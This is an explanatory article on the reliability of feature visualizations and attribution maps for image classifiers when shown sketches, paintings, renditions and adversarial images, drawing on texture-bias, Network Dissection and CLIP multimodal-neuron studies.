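# Do feature visualizations and attribution maps stay reliable on paintings, sketches and adversarial images?

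## What the two tools claim, and how an unusual image can break the claim

Feature visualization and attribution both use pictures to explain what an image-recognition network computes. A feature visualization is an image that a program generates to activate one small part of the network as strongly as possible. People take it to show what that part detects. An attribution map is a heatmap over an existing image that scores each region by how much it contributed to the network's output. People take it to show why the network produced that output.

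Researchers developed feature visualizations and attribution maps on networks trained on photographs, and mostly tested them on photographs too. Those tests don't settle whether the tools still work as explanations when the input is a charcoal sketch, an oil painting or a photograph that somebody has tampered with. The answer depends on what each tool is supposed to show.

### Units, layers and activations

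A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network turns that grid into a label through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the incoming grid, multiplying each filter's numbers by the grid numbers beneath them and adding the results. It then replaces negative sums with zero (ReLU) and passes the new grid to the next layer. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers in the filters, which are called weights.

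*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube. The cube's width and height correspond to positions in the image, and its depth corresponds to the layer's filters. Each cell holds an activation, a number that measures how strongly one filter responded at one position. A single cell is a neuron, and a slice containing one filter's responses at every position is a channel. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a channel.

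Units in early layers tend to respond to edges, and units in later layers to shapes and parts of objects. The last layer has one unit per class, whose activation is the class score. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The standard training set is ImageNet, whose competition version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. In GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Olah and colleagues found several channels that respond to floppy ears, each to a slightly different droopiness, length and surroundings. A unit counts as a concept detector once people have given it a label such as "floppy ears".

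A unit's label comes from looking at what activates it, so the label depends on which images people tried. Network Dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues, made this systematic by using a fixed collection of images, called a probing dataset, to decide what each unit detects. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) reports that the dataset has 63,305 images, with a meaning assigned to every pixel.

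### Feature visualization

Instead of searching a collection for images that activate a unit, one can build such an image:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$ (for a channel, the total over all positions), $R(x)$ is a regularizer that penalizes unnatural-looking images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program starts from noise or a blank image, computes how a small change in each pixel would change the bracketed quantity, nudges all pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

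Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for ImageNet classes, with the class score as $a(x)$ and the sum of squared pixel values as $R(x)$. They maximized the raw score rather than the probability, because an image can raise the probability of "goose" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The optimization stops at a local optimum, so the resulting image activates the unit strongly but may not be the one that activates it most.

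Every feature visualization is to some degree a product of the regularizer as well as the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that without a regularizer the result is mostly noise and high-frequency patterns, which excite the unit but do not occur in real life. To avoid this, researchers have penalized differences between neighbouring pixels, or jittered, rotated and rescaled the image at every step so that only robust patterns survive, or limited the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. The generator gives the most photorealistic pictures, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a convincing dog's eye may come from the generator and not from the unit.

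Careful authors print dataset examples, the real images that activate the unit most, next to the synthesized image, because each helps correct misreadings of the other. Floppy ears in photographs appear with the rest of the dog, so dataset examples alone can hardly separate an ear detector from a dog detector. Optimization can, because it can produce the ears without the dog. But it usually yields one extreme picture, which may show only one facet of what the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a GoogLeNet channel whose visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they had the program produce several different images, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The dataset examples supported this reading and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another channel responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies,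 a combination that no single word describes.

### Attribution maps

An attribution method takes one image and one output, usually a class score, and assigns each pixel or region a number for its contribution to that output. The simplest version uses the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Their map shows the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel.

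A gradient map measures sensitivity, or which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. This can differ greatly from how much each pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map assigns $x$ zero attribution, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

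Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in output. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

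The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. With that baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at every ink pixel of a drawing in pure black ink, so the drawn lines receive no attribution and the white paper receives all of it, whatever the network computes.

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer rather than with pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), chose that layer as the best compromise between object-level content and spatial detail.

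1. Run the image through the network and choose a class $c$ with score $y^c$, before softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to each activation $A^k_{ij}$ of the chosen layer, where $k$ is the channel and $i, j$ the position.
3. Average these gradients over the $Z$ positions of each channel, which gives one weight per channel: $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
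4. Add the channels' activation grids with those weights and set negative totals to zero: $L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\big)$.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and lay it on top as a heatmap.

Step 4 discards negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the classifier VGG-16.

All attribution maps show which parts of an image mattered to the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. A hot spot on a cat's face could reflect the outline or the fur. Ponnock (2026) makes a related point in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* about attention maps, the corresponding heatmaps in transformer networks. Small networks that had learned to copy another network's attention almost exactly still differed in how much accuracy they kept on unusual images, depending on how long they had trained.

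The two tools also differ in scope. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) explains that attribution concerns the response to an individual image, while feature visualization concerns a unit's general sensitivity. If a unit labeled "bird head" stays inactive on drawn bird heads, the general claim that it detects bird heads is false, or at least too broad. An attribution map applies to only one image, so each new image tests the method again, and success on a thousand photographs is only indirect evidence about the next painting.

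### What counts as an unusual image

*Natural shift* means real images from a source that training left out. The people who collected ImageNet were told to take "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys, mostly from Flickr. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, erred on 7.9% of ordinary images from those classes and on 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including some flipped or rotated copies where a search for "sketch of" the class returned too few. AlexNet, an older network,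 classified about 12% of them correctly. These results are old, but both collections are still in use. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) tests on both, and so does Ponnock.

Whether an image is unusual depends on the training set. Networks trained on huge web collections may already have been trained on thousands of cartoons. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) urges caution about the strong ImageNet-R results of networks trained on Instagram images or on JFT-300M, another very large collection. Outsiders did not know how many renditions those collections contained.

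*Adversarial images* are ordinary images with a small change computed to alter the network's output, or to alter the heatmap while leaving the output the same. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than a set limit, $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the setting in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, each colour value changes by at most 4 of 255 brightness steps, which a viewer will seldom notice. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the network's error; projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within the limit. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lowers the limit to half a brightness step because attacks succeed so easily on networks without special training. Adversarial images are computed separately for each network, while a collection of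 sketches is the same for all of them.

*Synthetic images* are generated by a program and resemble nothing in the training set. They include feature visualizations and the photographs with greyed-out blocks that several tests of attribution maps require. Some collections are borderline, such as Stylized ImageNet, which contains photographs put through artistic filters that destroy their texture.

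### The two questions of trust

In 2018, Olah and colleagues raised two worries about their own work in a section titled "How Trustworthy Are These Interfaces?" The first was whether neurons have a relatively consistent meaning across different input images, and whether feature visualization shows that meaning accurately. The second was whether attribution makes sense at all, and whether any existing method can be trusted.

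They were fairly confident about neurons, at least for GoogLeNet. They had visualized units without a learned generator, looked at images across the whole range of activation, and tried to produce varied images that excite the same unit. They listed no test specifically on drawings or paintings. They conceded that some units respond to mixtures such as cats and cars and that adversarial images can fool a unit, but they thought a unit could be called a detector without being flawless. They were more cautious about attribution. The relation between neighbouring layers is close to linear, so credit is easy to assign. Over many layers, inputs interact, and the credit an input receives can depend on the path used to add up the contributions. They did not think this dominated their results, but they based that view on experience rather than measurement.

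### A wrong network or a wrong explanation

A network trained on photographs may classify a pencil sketch of a cat, with the face in outline and dense hatching on the body, as "cat" or as "mop". Wang and colleagues report that AlexNet classified a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop with 74% confidence, probably because of the drawn fur. An attribution map is faithful if it marks the regions that produced the output, whether or not the output is right.

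| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Output "cat" (right)** | The ears and whiskers raised the score, and the map marks them. | The hatching raised the score, which happened to favour "cat", but the map marks the face. |
| **Output "mop" (wrong)** | The hatching raised the score for "mop", and the map marks the hatching. | The hatching raised the score for "mop", but the map marks the face. |

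People are likely to misjudge a faithful map of a wrong answer and an unfaithful map of a right one. The faithful map looks strange, so they may blame the map instead of the network. The unfaithful map looks perfect, so the viewer concludes that the network recognizes drawn cat faces, and learns otherwise only when it fails on a sketch without hatching.

A photograph shows how useful the bottom-left cell can be, where the network fails but the explanation works. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) built maps by covering an image with thousands of random masks and averaging the masks, each weighted by the score that the masked image received. ResNet-50 had mistakenly detected a cow in a picture of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that black sheep were scarce in the training data.

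An attribution map may be unstable because the network relies on different evidence or because the attribution method is at fault, among other possible causes, and these are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving network from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of them from artifacts of the test itself, so they argued from axioms. Comparing maps before and after a change to the image does not resolve this either. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that after a flip or a rotation the label may stay the same while the network relies on a different region. A faithful map ought to move in that case. Conversely, two maps may agree even though the evidence behind the two outputs differs, if the method is not sensitive to what changed.

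The same distinction applies to units. A unit computes the same function on a sketch as on a photograph, so strictly its meaning cannot change, but its description can be wrong. Suppose a unit labeled "dog head" does not respond to a line drawing of a dog. If the unit detected fur texture all along, as with the channel that responded to a spoon, the label was wrong and the unit did not malfunction. If the label was accurate for photographs but the network never learned a detector that extends to line drawings, the limitation is in the network, and the label only needs the words "in photographs" added.

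### The measures

*Intersection over union* measures how much two regions overlap, such as the area where a unit is strongly active and the area that people marked as "cat". It is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect match gives 1. If the cat covers 300 pixels and the unit is active on 200, of which 100 lie on the cat, the value is 100/400, or 0.25.

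The *pointing game* uses only the hottest point of an attribution map. The point counts as a hit if it falls inside the box that people drew around the object, so hits are easy to get when the object fills the frame. The score is the fraction of points that are hits.

Both measures assess localization, which can differ from faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network relied on the road to output "car", a faithful map marks the road, but scoring the map against the box around the car treats this as an error. They therefore proposed measures based on the network rather than on human annotation.

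*Deletion* removes pixels from an image, starting with those the map ranks most important, and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. *Insertion* restores pixels in the same order, starting from a blurred or blank image, so a large area is good. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, and prefers deletion because its test images stay closer to the original. But a half-erased image is itself an unusual input, which alone can lower the probability.

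*Rank correlation* sorts the regions of two maps by importance and compares the orders. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. What it measures depends on the second map. It measures stability if the second map comes from the same method on a slightly altered image, and resemblance to human attention if the second map records where people looked. Correlation with an occlusion map, which records how the score changes as each patch is covered in turn, is evidence of faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues made this last comparison on 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, reached 0.168. They reasonably concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and it comes from ordinary photographs.

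## Detectors learned from photographs, shown sketches and paintings

A unit that people have labelled "cat head" from photographs may depend on the outline, the fur, the colours or the eyes. A line drawing keeps the outline and drops most of the rest, while a painting may keep the colours but replace the fur with brushstrokes. Whether the label still fits a drawn or painted cat therefore depends on which of these features the unit relies on. The best-known evidence on this comes from experiments on whole networks.

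### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed the same images to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They started with 160 photographs of everyday objects on a white background, all of which the four networks classified correctly. Removing the colour reduced accuracy only a little. The networks did much worse than people when each object was filled with black to leave a silhouette, and the gap was wider still when only the edges were kept.

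Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that networks may fail on silhouettes and edge images because these look nothing like photographs and are therefore unfamiliar, so the failures don't prove that the networks need texture. To test this, they used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images with natural-looking statistics in which texture and shape disagree. ResNet-50 classified one of these images, which has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

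Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in a control experiment where Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture images instead of using style transfer.

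The preference for texture comes largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by replacing the texture of every ImageNet image with the style of a randomly chosen painting. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of normal ImageNet images but only 16.4% of the stylized ones. After training on the stylized images, the same architecture reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on normal images, and its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. A network can also do well on ImageNet without learning outlines. A ResNet-50 variant that can only combine evidence from windows of 9 by 9 pixels, usually far too small to contain a cat's head, still reached 70.0% on normal ImageNet, against 10.0% on the stylized version.

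### The 2025 challenge

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict images favoured texture. The "textures" also carried colour and pieces of shape. This is easy to see for man-made objects, because the texture source was often a photograph of many copies of the object, so a clock "texture" contains clock faces. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did, and a network that adds up evidence across positions will favour whichever cue covers more of them. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

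Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts whole, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs. CLIP is a network trained on images paired with captions.

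| | Outline broken (3 × 3) | Parts broken (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling the pieces in the 6 by 6 grid kept their texture but reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by almost three quarters, which suggests that texture alone is not enough for recognition. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. The classes with unusually high texture reliance included the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the stingray and the American alligator.

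But the comparison between the columns is uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured both treatments on 800 images and found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so the filter could be expected to reduce accuracy less. Shuffling also creates seams that no photograph contains, a problem they acknowledge. On the full set of 1,000 classes, where telling similar breeds and species apart matters, smoothing the texture left only 62% of accuracy on average, and shuffling left 24%.

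The 2025 experiments refute the claim that an ordinary ResNet-50 recognizes objects by texture alone, but they don't show that texture matters little. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies on small-scale evidence, both surface patterns and the contours of parts, and gives the overall outline less weight than people do. How much it relies on patterns versus contours matters a great deal for drawings, because a line drawing can preserve the contour of an ear but leaves out most of the fur.

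### What a line drawing would do to "fur" and "cat head"

A unit labelled "fur" should stay inactive on a cat drawn in bare outline, and the label would still be right, because the drawing shows no fur. But if the unit responds to any dense pattern of fine strokes, it will also respond to a hatched shadow under a table, and "fur" is then too narrow a label. AlexNet may have classified the sketched Afghan hound as a mop because of units like this.

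"Cat head" is harder to judge. For example, two units might each take three inputs, for fur, ears and eyes, with each input equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Unit A computes 3 × fur + ears + eyes − 2.5, and unit B computes fur + 2 × ears + 2 × eyes − 2.5. Both replace negative results with zero.

| Image | Unit A (mostly fur) | Unit B (mostly parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat's head | 2.5 | 2.5 |
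| Photograph of a fur coat | 0.5 | 0 |
| Line drawing of a cat's head | 0 | 1.5 |

In photographs the two units are nearly indistinguishable. Cat heads fill the list of top dataset examples for both. The fur coat would reveal the difference, but it activates unit A too weakly to make the list, so anyone would label both units "cat head". On the drawing, unit A stays inactive and unit B responds at 60% of its former strength. Real units have hundreds of inputs but present the same difficulty, which is why the dispute over texture matters for labels. The dispute can't settle any particular label, because a network's accuracy depends on all its units together and the network may contain units of both kinds.

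### Whole layers on drawings

In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) examined how a network processes drawings internally. A professional artist drew 42 objects both as line drawings that closely follow the contours of a photograph and as looser sketches with distorted contours and proportions. VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, correctly named 79% of the photographs, 14% of the line drawings and 2% of the sketches. People correctly named 97%, 96% and 90%.

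Singer and colleagues compared the internal activations one layer at a time. They computed how different the layer's activation patterns were for every pair of objects (one minus the correlation between the patterns), separately for photographs, drawings and sketches. They then computed the rank correlation between the resulting lists. A high correlation between the photograph list and the drawing list means that when photographs of two objects produce similar activation patterns, drawings of them do too.

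The correlation between photographs and drawings increased up to the fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks, then fell sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches was lower throughout and came close to zero just before the output. In a copy of VGG-16 with random weights, the correlation also rose early but did not fall later. So part of the early agreement comes from the architecture, and training caused the later disagreement.

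The method doesn't test units individually, so this result doesn't show that single units in the middle of the network respond to the same things in drawings as in photographs. Swapping the activations for the drawings among the units, in the same way for every drawing, would give each unit another unit's responses but leave every correlation between two drawings unchanged. A layer can therefore keep the relations between objects even if each of its units responds to something different from what it responds to in photographs.

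Singer and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell man-made from natural objects using a layer's activations. In the later layers, it worked when trained and tested on the same medium. A classifier trained on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs did no better than chance on drawings or sketches in any layer. The later layers still held the information about drawn objects, but in a form that a rule learned from photographs could not use. A unit's label is also a rule learned from photographs, so this result is a reason to doubt that labels carry over. The evidence is not strong, since each classifier had at most 42 training images and could easily have missed a modest overlap between media.

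Singer and colleagues also link poor recognition of drawings to reliance on texture. A VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet recognized 50% of the drawings, up from 14%, with no loss on photographs. The gain probably came from weaker reliance on texture, though the stylized images also exposed the network to brushstrokes and odd colours, which may account for some of it. They then froze the first four blocks of the original network and retrained only the later layers on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on drawings rose to the level of photographs, while sketches remained difficult. The frozen layers evidently already supplied enough information about drawings, and the later layers caused the poor accuracy. Researchers also tend to find the units they label with object parts and whole objects in these later layers.

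Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar loss on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. They studied fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. ResNet-50 has only one such layer, its last. For each image, they multiplied each connection's weight by the activation passing through it and marked the connection as significant if the product exceeded a threshold. A class's profile is how often its images make each connection significant. They compared profiles using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

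| Network | Mean divergence between classes, ImageNet | Same, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32 (a transformer) | 0.121 | 0.034 |

On renditions, the connections that matter for one class are much more like those that matter for another. Some of the drop may come from the choice of classes, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. The supporting evidence is also mixed. Khaitan and Banerjee write that the images within a class become more varied on ImageNet-R, but their figure for InceptionV3 changes in the opposite direction, from 0.299 to 0.265. Three alternative measures of class separation did not consistently distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Knowing that a connection has become less specific to a class is also not enough to tell whether the unit at either end still responds to its concept.

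### Single channels on paintings

Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) studied individual units in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks for artistic images*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, continuing its training on 80,000 WikiArt works in 25 artistic styles. For single channels, they made a feature visualization before and after fine-tuning and collected the 100 artworks that activated the channel most at each stage. The percentage of works on both lists shows how much the channel changed. Two lists of 100 drawn at random from the roughly 70,000 training images would share about one work in every seven comparisons.

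The lists from before fine-tuning come closest to answering the question, because they show which artworks a channel learned from photographs responds to most strongly. One channel, whose visualization showed arches, already had many pictures of buildings in its top 100. Fine-tuning changed it only a little, towards larger arches, and 46 of the 100 works stayed on the list. The label "arch", chosen from photographs, would have been a fair guide to this channel's behaviour on paintings.

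Other channels changed more. One channel's visualization looked like a flower before fine-tuning and a house pediment afterwards. Another became a detector of red and blue drapery, and many of its top images now showed figures in blue dresses, such as the Virgin Mary. A third came to respond to blue mountains. Their old labels would be wrong for the fine-tuned network, but this isn't a failure to generalize, because fine-tuning altered the weights and the units now compute different functions. People who adapt a photographic network to art should therefore relabel its units.

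Channels in the lowest layers barely changed, and the overlap between the lists fell steadily towards the output. Near the output, some channels came to respond to a whole style, such as Japanese *ukiyo-e* prints or Renaissance painting, but Gonthier and colleagues could see this only in the dataset examples, not in the feature visualizations. Two fine-tuning runs with identical settings could also turn the same channel into quite different detectors, so a channel's label from photographs doesn't determine its label after training on art.

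Paintings may also be an easier case than drawings. Gonthier and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on nearly monochrome drawings did change the lowest layers, and they infer that paintings are statistically closer to photographs. Their arch channel is therefore poor evidence of how a network responds to arches drawn in pen and ink.

Even for paintings, a top-100 list is seriously limited as evidence because it always contains 100 images, however weakly the channel responds to them. A channel could respond to painted arches a tenth as strongly as to photographed ones and still produce such a list. The list also doesn't show how many painted arches the channel missed. Gonthier and colleagues selected the channels they display, and they warn that many others did not change or made no sense to a human viewer. Geirhos, Burgert and their colleagues measured accuracy,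 Singer and colleagues compared whole layers, and Khaitan and Banerjee compared classes. Among these experiments, the only evidence about single units on paintings comes from a few hand-picked channels of one network, and there is none about single units on sketches. The better-known examples of units that respond to drawings come from CLIP, whose training data was very different.

### How far a guarantee on a label reaches

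Direct tests of whether labels carry over are lacking, but *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) works out what a careful labelling procedure can guarantee. Methods like Network Dissection score how well each candidate concept matches a unit's activations on the probing dataset and keep the best match. Yan and colleagues observe that this is roughly machine learning in reverse, since it searches for a concept that fits a given unit, while training searches for a network that fits given labels. The standard theory of how far results on a sample hold for the population it came from therefore applies to labels too.

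Let $f$ be the unit, $C$ the list of candidates, $\hat{c}$ the concept that scores best on $n$ probing images, and $c^*$ the concept that would score best on the whole population of images. If the list is finite and the images are independent draws from that population, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat{c}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{sim}(f,c^*) - 2r, \qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

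Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the score on the population, and this value of $r$ applies when the score is accuracy, the fraction of images on which the unit is active and the concept present, or the unit inactive and the concept absent. With 1,198 candidate labels, the 63,305 images of the Network Dissection collection and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.009, so the chosen label's population accuracy is within 0.02 of the best candidate's. With 1,000 images, it is within 0.15.

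Accuracy is a lenient score, because a unit that never activates agrees with a rare concept on almost every image. Intersection over union is stricter, but its $n$ counts only images where the unit is active or the concept is present. With 200 such images for each candidate, the margin is about 0.33, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Yan and colleagues measure the stability of a unit's label with the bootstrap. They draw images at random from the probing dataset, with replacement, until they have a new collection of the same size, and then label the unit again. Over 100 runs, the most frequent Network Dissection label appeared on average in 79.2% of runs for ResNet-50, 91.3% for the transformer ViT-B/16, and only 27.8% for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network more recent than ResNet-50. They recommend replacing the single label with a set of concepts that together account for,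 say, 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is on the candidate list and beats every other candidate by a clear margin.

None of this shows that a label assigned using photographs also holds for drawings. The guarantee covers only the population the probing images came from, and resampling photographs yields only photographs. Units A and B from the cat example could both receive the label "cat head" in all 100 runs. Adding a few drawings would hardly help. If drawings made up 1% of the images, a label that was wrong on every drawing would lose only 0.01 in accuracy, which is less than the 0.02 that the guarantee allows even with 63,305 images.

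The results are useful as a filter, since there is little point in testing a ConvNeXt label on drawings if it changes from one sample of photographs to the next. They also show how many drawings a direct test would need. Suppose the label is fixed in advance and the test measures what fraction of drawn cats activate the unit. With a single candidate and 50 drawings, the same formula gives that fraction to within 0.19 at 95% confidence. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, though not all of them are independent. That is too few to detect a slight weakening, but enough to distinguish a unit that responds to most drawn cats from one that responds to almost none.

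## CLIP units that respond to photographs, drawings and written words

The best evidence that a single unit can respond to the same subject across media comes from CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images to captions. One of its units responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". The drawback is that a written word can activate such a unit when the object isn't in the picture.

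### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image network and a text network, and each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on images and accompanying text from the internet. At each step, the training program takes $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For each image it then reduces the loss

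$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other $N-1$. A matching term does the same for each caption.

CLIP can classify an image without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest caption. Another option is to train a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the image network's activations.

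Training on captions encourages CLIP's image network to produce similar vectors for the same subject in different media. For example, a film still and a comic panel may both have "Spider-Man" in their captions. Training also encourages the network to recognize written words, since words visible in a picture often appear in its caption. ImageNet training does little to encourage either, because nearly all its images are photographs and its labels name only the object.

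### The Spider-Man unit

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, identify the Spider-Man unit as unit 244 in the penultimate layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with a convolutional image network. Two of the researchers first noticed the unit from its dataset examples, which included costumed people, drawings and spiders. To label units in general, the team used dataset examples and feature visualizations. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each unit most, a test that earlier work on networks trained on photographs had little need for.

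They compare unit 244 with unit 483 of GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), which detects people in general. Unit 483 responds to photographed faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The label "person" therefore fits unit 483 on photographs but is misleading on drawings, while "Spider-Man" fits unit 244 on both.

The comparison illustrates the difference but can't explain it, because the two networks differ in architecture, training images and training task, and the two units detect different things. Spider-Man is also an easy subject because his costume has the same colours and web pattern in a photograph as in a comic. A unit could recognize both from these surface features, which a pencil sketch of an ordinary face doesn't have. Shared appearance can't account for the response to the word "spider", so that response is stronger evidence of a common concept.

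A unit with such varied triggers is hard to visualize. Ordinary feature visualization either blends the triggers into something nonsensical or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the synthesized image towards a chosen theme, or facet, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. They collect images of the theme and train a linear probe on the network's lower layers to tell them from ordinary images. Then they optimize

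$$x^* = \arg\max_x \Big[\, f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big) \Big]$$

Here $g$ computes the lower layer's activations from the image, $f$ computes the unit's activation from those, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term is the usual goal of activating the unit. The second rewards the theme, but weights each lower-layer activation by its influence on the unit. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler reward $w^\top g(x)$ and got much worse pictures. They believe the gradient helps by filtering out parts of the theme that don't affect the unit.

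Even with this filter, the second term always pushes towards the theme. A face in the "face" visualization shows what kind of face suits the unit, but is little evidence of how strongly real faces activate it. Measuring that requires real images, which Goh and colleagues counted for only a few units. For one that responds to Donald Trump, they gathered about 650 images across its full range of activation and sorted them by hand into categories. Among images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit also responded strongly to caricatures and effigies of him.

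Goh and colleagues point out that such a count doesn't show how many relevant images the unit misses. The top-100 lists for paintings have the same gap. The published evidence for the Spider-Man unit is a set of example images, with no figures comparing how often it responds to drawings and to photographs.

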